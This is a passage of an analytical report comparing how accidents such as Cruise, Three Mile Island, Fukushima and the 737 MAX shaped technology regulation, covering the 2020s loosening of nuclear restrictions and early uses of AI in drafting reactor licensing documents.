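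Competition from Waymo also made it harder to argue that the accident was a reason to reject driverless cars in general. Waymo was carrying passengers on the same streets, and Cruise's customers could easily switch to it. NHTSA had also been collecting crash reports from each company for two years by then, so officials could compare the two fleets instead of guessing from one terrible accident.

Cruise's concealment gave regulators a reason to act against Cruise alone, and it probably made the suspension much longer. Cruise changed the collision software on its 950 cars that November, within six weeks of the accident, but it never got its driverless permits back because officials had lost trust in the company, which new software could not restore. Cruise was already in some trouble before October. In August the DMV had asked it to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire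 truck.

Neither concealment nor NHTSA's detailed crash reports can be the whole explanation, because Uber bore most of the penalty in 2018 without a comparable cover-up and before NHTSA was collecting those reports. It may matter more that in both cases rivals kept working and the state could suspend one company at a time. Each accident also had only one victim. A crash that killed a busload of children, or a fault in a part that several makers share, would put much more pressure on officials to suspend every company.

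### Rules for the whole industry

Some rules have tightened for every company. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police can report a driverless car's traffic violations to the DMV, since there is no driver to ticket. The federal Transportation Department has also urged all developers to stop their cars getting in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

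Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the federal government is working on safety requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road, which would be a bigger change. NHTSA expects to identify driving skills it can assess with repeatable tests, but first plans to ask for public comment on how to do this.

Other rules have loosened. In June 2025 NHTSA gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and stopped requiring reports of the most minor damage. A year later it proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). The agency's head said it would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels (Claims Journal, *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels*, 2026). In July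 2026 Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car (Reason, *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race*, 2026).

Removing a pedal that nobody would use barely reduces safety. Less detailed crash reporting could do more harm, because detailed reports make it easier to punish one company without stopping the others.

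## How nuclear restrictions were loosened in the 2020s

Bans on nuclear power have lasted much longer than the suspensions of driverless cars, but many weakened in the 2020s. Belgium repealed its exit law and Italy passed a law to bring reactors back. The United States began reopening closed plants and letting companies start test reactors without a commercial license. Tightened rules can therefore be loosened again, though this often took a decade or more, and in some countries most of the reactors had closed before the law changed.

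### Bans and exit laws

| Place | Restriction | Reversal | Years between | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | exit law, 2003 | repeal, May 2025 | 22 | two of seven reactors left in service |
| Japan | reactors halted after the 2011 accident | policy change, August 2022 | 11 | 15 of 54 reactors restarted |
| Italy | referendum, 1987 | new nuclear law, September 2026 | 39 | no reactor authorized |
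| Switzerland | ban on new plants, 2017 | popular vote due in February 2027 | almost 10, if voters agree | ban in force |
| Taiwan | pledge to exit by 2025, made in 2016 | law allowing longer licenses, May 2025 | 9 | no reactor running |
| South Korea | phaseout policy, 2017 | new policy, 2022 | 5 | building new reactors |

In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Belgian government decided to keep the country's two newest reactors running ten years longer than planned. In May 2025, parliament repealed the law phasing out nuclear power, by 102 votes to 8 with 31 abstentions, and lifted the ban on new plants. Three of the seven reactors had already closed. Two more closed before the end of the year, because their owner, Engie, had spent years preparing for the phase-out and no longer wanted to run them.

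Japan never banned nuclear power, but it loosened its policy and restarted more reactors. In August 2022 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called for more restarts and for new reactors. A 2023 law lets reactors run past 60 years by not counting the time they spent shut down, and the February 2025 energy plan dropped the aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. Restarts have been slower than the policy changes. In January 2026 TEPCO, which owns the wrecked Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. This was the company's first restart since the accident and Japan's 15th.

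Italy's Senate gave its new nuclear law final approval on 23 September 2026. Zampano (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*, notes that the law does not authorize any reactor. It gives the government 12 months to write decrees on licensing, safety, waste and sites. Reaching this stage took three years, according to the energy minister, quoted in World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). Parliament had also passed a nuclear law in 2009, 22 years after the first referendum, but voters repealed it after Fukushima.

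In June 2026, the Swiss parliament backed lifting the country's ban on new nuclear plants, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026). Opponents then submitted more than 131,800 signatures, well over the 50,000 needed to force a popular vote, which is set for 28 February 2027. The main argument for lifting the ban is winter supply. Switzerland was short of about a fifth of the electricity it used last winter, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Opponents would rather spend the money on renewables, and solar plants already supply more than 2 terawatt-hours each winter.

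In May 2025, Taiwan's legislature voted to let reactors run for up to 20 more years, four days before the last one closed, at the Maanshan plant. In an August referendum, about 74 percent of voters supported restarting the plant, but the proposal failed because the yes votes came to less than a quarter of the electorate. The state power company later judged a restart feasible, subject to long safety inspections.

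Governments have also removed smaller restrictions. In 2024, Sweden removed its limit of ten reactors at three sites. Illinois, which had banned new reactors in 1987, passed a law in 2023 allowing small ones and another in January 2026 allowing large ones.

These cases took from 5 to 39 years, too wide a range to support a rule of thumb. They also come only from places that changed course or are trying to, which makes restrictions look shorter-lived than they are. Austria has kept its ban since 1978, and Germany is still dismantling its reactors. South Korea's phaseout was one government's policy and ended when the next president took office, whereas Italian governments had to overcome two referendums. A restriction may last longer when voters have approved it directly, although six cases are too few to establish this.

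### Reopening closed American plants

Three American nuclear plants are now returning to service. Their owners closed them between 2019 and 2022, mainly because they could not sell the electricity at a high enough price, not because of a ban. *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate* (Larson, 2026) treats the restarts as evidence of what regulators can do quickly, but they are at least as much evidence of a better market and federal money.

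Palisades in Michigan, which closed in May 2022, is the furthest along. Holtec took it over to dismantle it, then decided to restart it. Workers began loading fuel at the end of August 2026 but had to stop in September, when a fuel assembly tilted after the handling machine released it. In two weeks, engineers designed and built a machine to retrieve it. Combs reported in *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026) that the NRC allowed the retrieval. By 30 November all 204 assemblies were in place and the reactor vessel was closed, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still has to test the control and safety systems before starting the chain reaction.

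The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center, closed in 2019 and should restart in 2027. Its owner, Constellation, has a $1 billion federal loan and a 20-year contract to sell the power to Microsoft. The NRC finished its environmental review in September, but Constellation has also asked for one exemption and three license amendments, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). In June, federal energy regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights to Crane from another plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

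The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026) found that some people nearby are still worried. The reactor is scheduled to restart in 2027, 48 years after the accident at the neighboring reactor, though the accident kept it shut for only six of those years.

The third plant, Duane Arnold in Iowa, closed in 2020. Its owner plans to restart it around 2029 and sell most of the power to Google.

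### The ADVANCE Act and the executive orders

Congress began loosening reactor licensing before President Trump returned to office. The ADVANCE Act, which passed with large majorities from both parties in 2024, required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to update its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It also cut the hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to decide on license applications within 25 months for some reactors planned at existing nuclear sites.

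Trump went further in May 2025 with four executive orders meant to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. Besides setting the 18-month limit on licensing decisions, Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to overhaul its regulations. Executive Order 14301 required the Energy Department to speed up reactor testing. The other two dealt with military reactors and with the fuel supply and workforce.

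Much of the NRC's rule rewrite was still at the proposal stage in the autumn of 2026. In May the agency proposed a separate licensing route for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. In July, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page proposal. Another proposal, on 11 September, would cut requirements the NRC considers outdated, for both existing and new plants, according to Newsroom America. The proposals' exact effect will depend on the final text and possibly on the courts.

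### Test reactors without a commercial license

The Energy Department can authorize reactors that it controls for research, so companies in its Reactor Pilot Program can bypass NRC licensing and start a test reactor under the department's authority instead. The department still reviews the designs. A company first agrees with it on the design requirements and the safety analysis method, then prepares preliminary and final safety analyses for construction and operation. *US test reactors achieve milestones* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes this process as similar in many respects to the NRC's.

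The department chose 11 projects in August 2025 and wanted at least three to reach criticality by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. Four met that deadline.

| Company and reactor | First criticality |
|---|---|
| Antares, Mark-0 | 4 June 2026 |
| Valar Atomics, Ward 250 | June 2026 |
| Deployable Energy, Unity | end of June or 1 July 2026 |
| Aalo Atomics, Critical Test Reactor | 4 July 2026 |
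| Oklo, Groves | announced by 6 August 2026 |

Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months, according to the Department of Energy (2026). NRC staff took 18 months just to review TerraPower's application to build in Wyoming. This comparison makes the pilot program look faster than it should, because TerraPower wants to build a full-sized power plant and Aalo's first machine was a small test reactor. Still, Aalo's schedule suggests that American companies can build small test reactors quickly. Aalo's president, Yasir Arafat, said the physics had never been the hardest problem and that the country had forgotten how to build.

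### What zero-power criticality shows

The Energy Department described the Antares and Aalo tests as zero-power, meaning that the chain reaction sustains itself but splits so few atoms that the reactor gives off almost no heat. Oklo's Groves is also a low-power reactor.

Such a test checks the calculations behind the core by measuring how much fuel the core needs to become critical and how strongly each control rod holds back the reaction. At SL-1, measurements like these could show that the central rod alone was able to start the reactor. By running the test, a company also proves that it can obtain fuel, train operators and pass a safety review, which is a significant achievement for a start-up.

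A zero-power test can't show whether a reactor can handle heat. Just after shutdown, a reactor that has run for months still produces 6 or 7 percent of its earlier power through radioactive decay. The cooling system must remove more than 600 kilowatts if the reactor ran at 10 megawatts, but there is less than a single watt if it ran at 10 watts. This leftover heat melted the cores at Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

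Engineers also don't learn how the fuel, pipes and welds will hold up just by bringing a reactor to criticality. The Army's ML-1 reached criticality and produced electricity, but leaks and failed welds repeatedly shut it down. At SL-1, the boron strips bowed and deteriorated only as the reactor was used.

When Antares's reactor started, the Department of Energy announced that the test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". That overstates what a test at zero power can show. But the department also said that commercial versions would need further tests and an NRC license, and that later reactors could produce electricity from 2027.

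The low power makes a lighter review easier to defend. A core that has barely run contains few fission products that could escape, so an accident would mainly endanger people close to the reactor. This argument weakens as the companies raise the power, so the Energy Department's reviews will matter more then.

### The rule of 22 October 2026

An applicant with a novel reactor has to show the NRC that its safety features work, using analysis, tests, operating experience or a prototype. On 22 October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that also lets applicants do this by citing an earlier authorization of the design by the Energy Department or by the Defense Department, now called the Department of War.

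According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, the applicant must explain how the earlier authorization satisfies each NRC requirement it is meant to cover, and address any change in the design, site, hazards or assumptions behind the safety case. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) reported that the NRC received 136 comments on its draft and responded partly by clarifying that applicants must still meet every requirement. On 23 November the agency added voluntary guidance that matches some of its basic requirements to DOE and DOW reviews, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

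Executive Order 14300 called for the NRC to examine only the new risks of commercial use and not to revisit those that another department had already addressed. The resulting final rule is more cautious because it still lets the NRC judge whether the earlier work was good enough.

So far the rule probably saves little time, because zero-power data can support only the core physics part of an application. It could save much more after test reactors have run hot for months. Deep Fission, for example, which wants to put small reactors in mile-deep boreholes, might benefit. It hopes to turn its test reactor in Kansas into an NRC-licensed power plant, so the design and site would hardly change between the two approvals.

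### The critics and the answers to them

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the NRC must reach its own conclusions rather than copy other agencies'. In Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026), he calls the NRC's procedures flawed but "far more rigorous and transparent" than those of the two departments. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the rule was neither a shortcut nor a compromise, and that the NRC might be stricter than the departments in estimating the consequences of severe accidents and natural disasters.

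Nieh is right about the wording of the rule, but the critics have a better argument about how staff will apply it. An official who has 18 months to finish a review and already has another department's approval has good reason not to reopen old questions. In July 2025 E&E News reported that a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, had told NRC officials to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the other departments had tested. The October rule doesn't require that, but the report makes the worry harder to dismiss.

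Critics also doubt that the NRC is still independent. In June 2025 Trump fired one of its five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president gave no cause. The White House now also reviews the agency's major rules. Trump's supporters reply that elected leaders should control policy and that the NRC had become too slow. Even if they are right, a commissioner who can be fired over a decision may find it harder to refuse a license.

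The Energy Department has its own conflict of interest. It decides whether the pilot reactors are safe to start, but it also promotes them and set out to meet the president's deadline. The Atomic Energy Commission and Japan's trade ministry had similar double roles before accidents at reactors they oversaw.

Secrecy makes this worse. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety orders for the program and shared them with the companies but not the public. The rewrite cut hundreds of pages and weakened requirements for security, record-keeping and groundwater protection. The department said that removing unneeded rules would help innovation without making reactors less safe. Some of the old pages may well have been useless, but outsiders can't judge that without access to the new orders.

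Another objection to the rule announced in November is that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards will review fewer applications. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, Newsroom America reported, and Nieh says it will let the experts concentrate on new and serious problems. That is a reasonable use of a small committee if someone picks the right problems, but the trouble at Three Mile Island began with an ordinary valve.

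### Why governments changed their minds

Energy prices explain the timing best in Europe and Japan. European gas prices rose to more than ten times their usual level in August 2022, giving countries that imported fuel a strong reason to keep reactors running. Belgium had extended two reactors within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Kishida announced Japan's new policy that August. But Germany faced the same shortage and still closed its last reactors. Gas was also much cheaper by the time Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law and Italy passed a law to bring nuclear power back, so fear of the next shortage must have mattered more than the current price.

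Climate policy is a weaker explanation for the timing, because most of these governments had climate targets well before 2022 and still kept their restrictions. Climate targets probably made the change easier to defend, though. At the United Nations climate conference in 2023, more than 20 countries pledged to work toward tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050, and Italy's government cites its climate targets alongside energy security.

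In the United States, demand from data centers seems to matter more. Constellation signed 20-year contracts with Google and Amazon within about a week in autumn 2026. The contracts will support almost 1.1 gigawatts of extra nuclear capacity (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*). A contract of that length removes much of the risk that made utilities avoid new reactors. Data centers don't explain everything, though. Holtec began planning the Palisades restart in 2022, before the AI boom, and the plant's main customers are rural electric cooperatives.

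Fading memories of accidents may also help explain the growth in support for nuclear power, though they fit Japanese polls better than American ones. In February 2023, a majority in an Asahi Shimbun poll supported restarting reactors for the first time since Fukushima. In the United States, Gallup found 57 percent in favor of nuclear power in 2012, a year after the accident, 44 percent in 2016, when energy was cheap, and 61 percent in 2025. If fading memory were the main cause, support should have been lowest just after the accident. Americans seem to have responded more to the price and supply of energy.

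Memories of past accidents also fade too gradually to explain why so many governments acted between 2022 and 2026. Fading memories may have made it politically possible to loosen restrictions, while the gas crisis and rising electricity demand gave governments a reason to do so. Italy's experience in 2011 suggests that another accident could quickly make loosening them politically impossible again.

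### What went and what stayed

Governments have mostly repealed political decisions, such as closing dates and bans on construction. They have kept most of the safety requirements that followed the accidents.

| Country | Dropped or loosened | Still in force |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | closing dates, ban on new plants | safety reviews of the remaining reactors |
| Japan | aim of minimal reliance on nuclear power, 60-year limit as first written | independent regulator, standards of 2013 |
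| United States | fixed ten-mile emergency zone for new small reactors | ten-mile zone for large plants, resident inspectors, portable pumps and generators |

Japan's regulator still uses its powers. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because a fault beneath it might be active, the first refusal under the standards adopted after Fukushima. In January 2026 it stopped reviewing the Hamaoka plant when the owner, Chubu Electric, admitted that it might have chosen its earthquake data improperly. The regulator accepted the longer operating lives in 2023, but one of its five commissioners voted against them.

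In the United States, a rule the NRC adopted in 2023 lets the developer of a small reactor ask for an emergency planning zone that matches the danger, which may end at the site fence. A small reactor could then avoid the kind of dispute over evacuating neighbors that delayed Seabrook. A large new plant would still need the ten-mile plan. The proposal of September 2026 also covers the oversight of existing plants, so more of the requirements that date from Three Mile Island could still change.

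## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Fifteen accidents are too few for statistics, but comparing them rules out some explanations of why some accidents stop a technology and others barely slow it. In the table, "skipped safeguard" covers both tests that managers left out and warnings they put off acting on. Fukushima has two rows because Japan and Germany reacted so differently.

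| Case | Known safeguard skipped? | Deaths | Halt | Lasting rule or change | Spillover | Other causes of decline | Restriction lifted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, 1954 | no | 56 | 54 months | fatigue test on a complete, unused cabin | little | bigger rival jet | yes, after redesign |
| SL-1, 1961 | yes | 3 | up to 2 years at other Idaho reactors | stuck-rod rule | other Idaho reactors | cheap diesel, Vietnam War | halt yes, rule no |
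| Apollo 1, 1967 | yes | 3 | 20 months | limits on flammable material | none | none | yes |
| Challenger, 1986 | yes | 7 | 32 months | most satellites moved off the shuttle | satellite launches | unrealistic flight schedule | for crews only |
| Columbia, 2003 | yes | 7 | 30 months | heat-shield checks in orbit, shuttle retirement | none | late replacement | yes, until 2011 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | no | 0 | 17 months for full-power licenses | operator training, inspectors, evacuation plans | all American reactors | weak demand, high interest | partly |
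| Chernobyl, 1986 (Italy) | yes | about 30 soon after, up to 4,000 projected | since 1987 | nuclear exit | all Italian reactors | small industry | law passed in 2026, no reactor yet |
| Fukushima, 2011 (Japan) | yes | 1 from radiation, about 2,300 from hardship | 4 years or more for most reactors | new regulator, standards of 2013 | all Japanese reactors | local opposition | partly, 15 of 54 restarted |
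| Fukushima, 2011 (Germany) | yes | as above | permanent | nuclear exit by 2023 | all German reactors | earlier exit law, flat demand | no |
| R101, 1930 | yes | 48 | permanent | end of British program | R100 scrapped | budget crisis, airplanes | no |
| *Hindenburg*, 1937 | no | 36 | permanent | end of hydrogen passenger flights | *Graf Zeppelin* | flying boats, no helium | no |
| Concorde, 2000 | partly | 113 | 15 months | lined tanks, stronger tires | none | high costs, weak demand | yes, retired in 2003 |
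| *Titan*, 2023 | yes | 5 | permanent for its maker | none binding by mid-2026 | little | funding pressure | no |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | yes | 346 | 20 months | disclosure and limits on delegation | some | pandemic, unfinished engineering | yes |
| Uber, 2018 | yes | 1 | 9 months | voluntary guidance in Pennsylvania | little | losses, pandemic | yes |
| Cruise, 2023 | no | 0 | 14 months, then closure | none specific | little | cost, competition | no |

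Ten of the accidents clearly involved a skipped safeguard, but these did not reliably bring a harsher reaction than the others. Three Mile Island was fully licensed, and its accident still led to new requirements for every American reactor. *Titan*'s maker rejected outside approval, yet three years after the accident neither the United States nor Canada had a binding new rule for submersibles.

### Why deaths predict so little

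The two 737 MAX crashes killed about 115 times as many people as the Apollo 1 fire, yet the halts that followed differed in length by only a week. Some risk analysts have modeled the social cost of an accident as N^α, where N is the number of deaths. They usually set α above 1 because one large accident seems worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. With α at 1.5, an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* argues against using any function of N, partly because accidents are also signals of future trouble. Three Mile Island illustrates the problem, because it killed no one and the formula would therefore give it a social cost of zero.

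The strength of the signal depends on how much people already knew. According to Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, a couple of fatal accidents can greatly raise the perceived risk of a new product such as a driverless car, but hardly change anyone's view of a product with a long statistical record. A simple model gives an idea of the difference. If the earlier evidence is worth a crashes in b flights, then after x more crashes in n more flights the best estimate of the crash rate is

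(a + x) / (b + n)

A strong reaction to an early accident can be reasonable because there is less evidence about a new aircraft's safety. If an established jet has had 20 crashes in 20 million flights, one more crash in the next 80,000 flights raises its estimated crash rate by about 5 percent. If a new aircraft is expected to be equally safe, but the evidence is only as strong as a record of one crash in a million flights, the same crash raises its estimated rate by 85 percent.

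Deaths also do little to predict policy change in research on natural disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries that had scored their own progress on 22 disaster-safety activities from 1 to 5. Countries that suffered more deaths, losses or disasters than usual between 2007 and 2011 did not improve more afterward, and the relationship was slightly negative. Self-scoring weakens the result, because a government may mark itself down after a disaster exposes its failings. The comparison with hardware accidents is also limited, because a flood has no manufacturer to punish or license to suspend.

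### Explanations that fit better

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern and large economic effects. Dread of radiation could explain why nuclear accidents had the widest spillover. An air crash does its physical damage in a day, while Japan's science ministry estimated that radioactive cesium from Fukushima had contaminated 11,580 square miles of land. But Three Mile Island contaminated almost nothing, so fear of contamination may matter more than contamination itself.

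Countries reacted differently to the same accident, and dread can't explain why. *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster* (Hoffman and Durlak, 2016) compares official reports on Fukushima from the United States, France and Germany. American and French officials presented the meltdowns as a technical problem that better preparation would solve. German officials began similarly, but three things made the accident seem more relevant to Germany. Renewable energy companies were ready to replace the reactors, protest groups stressed the similarities between Germany and Japan, and a prominent national committee treated nuclear power as an ethical question.

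Only one of the three countries changed course, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these three factors. Merkel also had her predecessors' exit plan to return to. Climate policy is a poor predictor. Britain, Germany and Japan all had ambitious targets before the accident, but *Climate policies after Fukushima* found essentially no change in British energy policy.

*Policy Shock* (2017), a book edited by Balleisen and three other Duke University scholars, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists conditions that separate significant reforms from cosmetic ones. They include a stalled reform that the government already wanted, severe harm, clear villains and victims, a sense that it could happen here, a persuasive story and repeated accidents. Germany's old exit law fits the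 first condition. The authorities withdrew the Comet's certificate and grounded the 737 MAX only after repeated crashes, whereas NASA stopped crewed flights after a single accident each time.

Whether hardware returned to service depended a good deal on whether it had a substitute, which is a matter of degree. American astronauts could ride on Soyuz while the shuttle was grounded after Columbia, and Japan could burn imported gas, at a high price. It is easy to decide afterward that a substitute was good enough.

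A shared fault matters more to spillover than the number of owners. Dozens of utilities owned American reactors, and all of them faced new rules after Three Mile Island because operators elsewhere could have made similar mistakes. Separate ownership still helps explain why regulators could stop Cruise without stopping Waymo. Galasso and Luo review studies of product recalls, which found more spillover when buyers knew little about the safety of rival products. How much buyers knew depended on how strict the rules were, how developed the industry was and whether its firms shared practices.

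Finding the cause shortened the halts less than one might expect. Investigators never identified the spark that started the Apollo 1 fire, and Boeing had new software two months into a grounding that lasted 20 months. Knowing the cause may do more to keep the new rules narrow, as with the stuck-rod rule, although Idaho's other new procedures were broader.

Concealment mainly affects which company bears the consequences, as with Cruise. Poor communication can do similar damage without any intent to deceive. In *Three Mile Island and lessons in crisis communication*, Pell (2020) blames the plant operator's blunders for creating mistrust and letting misinformation spread.

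### When an accident speeds up invention

Fear of an accident can also create a market for safer designs. In October 2009 a Los Angeles medical center disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose. It had used the wrong settings on its CT scanners, which combine X-rays from many angles into detailed images.

To measure the effect on invention, Galasso and Luo compared patents on radiation safety with patents on other features of radiation devices. The basic calculation is

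(S after − S before) − (O after − O before)

where S is the number of safety patents and O the number of other patents. Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected both groups. Safety patents rose by more than 100 percent relative to the others. That could overstate the increase if inventors had simply moved from other features to safety, but the result held up with control groups that the scare was less likely to affect.

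Applications to sell new radiation devices also rose. Companies with no part in the overdoses contributed to the rise, new firms entered the market, and the largest existing firms produced a bigger share of the innovations. Some improvements were simple alerts. Others revived a method of building the image that had long been set aside because it was slower and gave poorer pictures, but it allowed much lower doses. Hospitals replaced their scanners faster, even though they performed far fewer high-radiation scans.

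At the same time, the Food and Drug Administration's approval times for radiation devices rose substantially relative to those for other devices, according to Galasso and Luo (2020), in *Online Appendices*. The scare therefore encouraged companies to develop safer machines but delayed their arrival in hospitals.

The economists' model helps explain when such a scare increases innovation overall. Money moves from riskier products to safer ones, and total innovation is likely to rise if existing products are much less safe than science allows. This fits the Comet, because engineers still had a lot to learn about making cabins resist cracks. It also fits the opposite outcome for German airships, whose makers could not get the helium they needed for a less flammable version.

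The CT scare involved no recall, so it may be a poor guide to accidents that ground a whole fleet. An earlier study by the same economists found a very different effect in medical implants, where innovation fell heavily after American polymer suppliers faced a sharp rise in the risk of lawsuits and restricted sales. Companies that have had no accident can still lose an essential part or material because a supplier fears lawsuits.

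### Which rules taught engineers something

*Lessons of Disaster* (Birkland, 2006) distinguishes learning from a mere change in policy. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a new rule would have exposed the original fault. A fatigue test on an unused cabin would have exposed the Comet's, and the stuck-rod rule would have prohibited SL-1's core. Inspecting every finished MAX more closely would not have revealed the fault in MCAS. Evacuation plans around reactors are harder to classify, because they can save lives even if engineers learn nothing about reactors from them.

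Another way is to check whether failures became rarer. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied unplanned outages at American reactors before and after Three Mile Island. Most such outages begin with a sudden shutdown, which puts extreme stress on equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident. The researchers used a Cox proportional hazards model, which has the general form

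h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h(t) is the chance of an outage at time t for a reactor that has run without one until then, h₀ is how that chance usually varies over time, and x stands for conditions such as whether the accident has happened yet. A negative β means a condition is associated with fewer outages. They reported that the risk of an outage fell after the accident.

The improvement continued for decades. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports about 530 unplanned shutdowns in 1985 and a nearly tenfold fall in the average by 2007. But utilities lose money whenever a reactor stops, so they had their own reason to prevent shutdowns. Even if the new rules caused most of the fall, national figures can't show which of the hundreds of rules helped. Comparing plants that adopted a particular rule at different times would be more informative.

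According to Wiener and Bennear (2019), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, agencies usually review their own old rules one at a time and concentrate on relevance and cost. Such reviews can make a rule cheaper, but they are unlikely to show how much a whole set of overlapping rules has improved safety.

Rules written in a hurry are more likely to miss the fault that caused the accident. *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano's study of American financial laws, finds that laws passed in a crisis often skip hearings and leave less room for amendments, although they have a much greater regulatory effect than other laws. The 2020 aircraft certification law followed an 18-month congressional investigation, which may be why its main provisions so closely matched what went wrong with MCAS.

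### The accidents that changed little

People easily remember famous backlashes but tend to forget accidents that changed nothing, so backlashes can seem more common than they are. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 of 100 serious accidents cause a backlash. If people remember all 10 but only 5 of the other 90, two-thirds of the accidents they remember caused a backlash, even though the true share is one in ten.

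Most cases in the table are there because they are well known, so they can't show how often accidents lead to long halts. *Policy Shock* has a similar limit by design. In its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they mostly chose cases where rules did change, because they wanted to study how that happens. They suggest that Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have brought no significant change in regulation. The explosions on Starship's seventh and eighth flights are similar examples from hardware, since each was followed by another launch within three months.

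The problem also affects the search for predictors. Finding a clear villain in every famous backlash would mean little if most forgotten accidents had one too. To check, researchers would need a list of accidents compiled by someone who didn't know what happened next.

Even famous disasters don't always increase support for stricter laws. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, studied votes in the US House of Representatives after five disasters, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez spill. On average, members were less likely to support bills tied to the disasters, although liberals from the Northeast often became more supportive. The study covered 380 pieces of environmental legislation, but only 15 bills came directly after the disasters, according to *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of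 Congress* (2007). Those bills may also have been more ambitious than usual, which could explain the lower support even if members cared no less about safety.

Accidents with little political effect can still be useful to engineers. *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, a study of nuclear safety, finds that the industry learned a great deal from some minor reactor incidents, though they received much less attention than the three famous accidents.

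## Would skipping certification for AI-designed hardware save time?

The AI industry already has a strong interest in faster reactor licensing because its data centers need power. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) describes a plan by the company Atomic Canyon and a research laboratory to simulate new designs on powerful computers and automate parts of the safety review with AI. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that fast-tracking of this kind undermines nuclear regulation for the sake of AI.

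### More applications and faster paperwork

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (October 2025) warned that a surge of applications would test the NRC's capacity. The agency has coped so far. In November 2026, the NRC (2026) issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor project. The permit covers four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, and staff finished the safety review a month early, according to *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump as Democrats Prepare to Take Over*, by August (2026). Dow has not yet decided whether to build the plant, so the quick permit may not lead to electricity any sooner.

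Licensing was much slower a few years ago. According to Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, the process took seven years and cost $500 million for NuScale, which makes small reactors. Much of the contact between the NRC and applicants consists of questions, answers and audits, which AI could plausibly speed up.

AI can already draft some licensing documents. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that software from the company Everstar had turned an existing safety analysis into a 208-page part of an NRC application in one day, which would take a team of people four to six weeks. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the expert who checked it considered it a normal first draft, but the software had trouble telling a safety limit from an operating range. Confusing the two is a serious mistake, because operators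 expect a temperature or pressure to stay within its operating range, whereas it must never pass its safety limit.

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu et al., 2026) describes another test, in which AI wrote the opening chapter of a safety analysis for an imaginary reactor. Reviewers expected AI to halve the effort of writing such documents. An opening chapter mostly describes the plant and site, so it is probably easier to write than an accident analysis. But the test used GPT-4o, an old model due to be retired from the government's cloud the following month, and newer models should do better.

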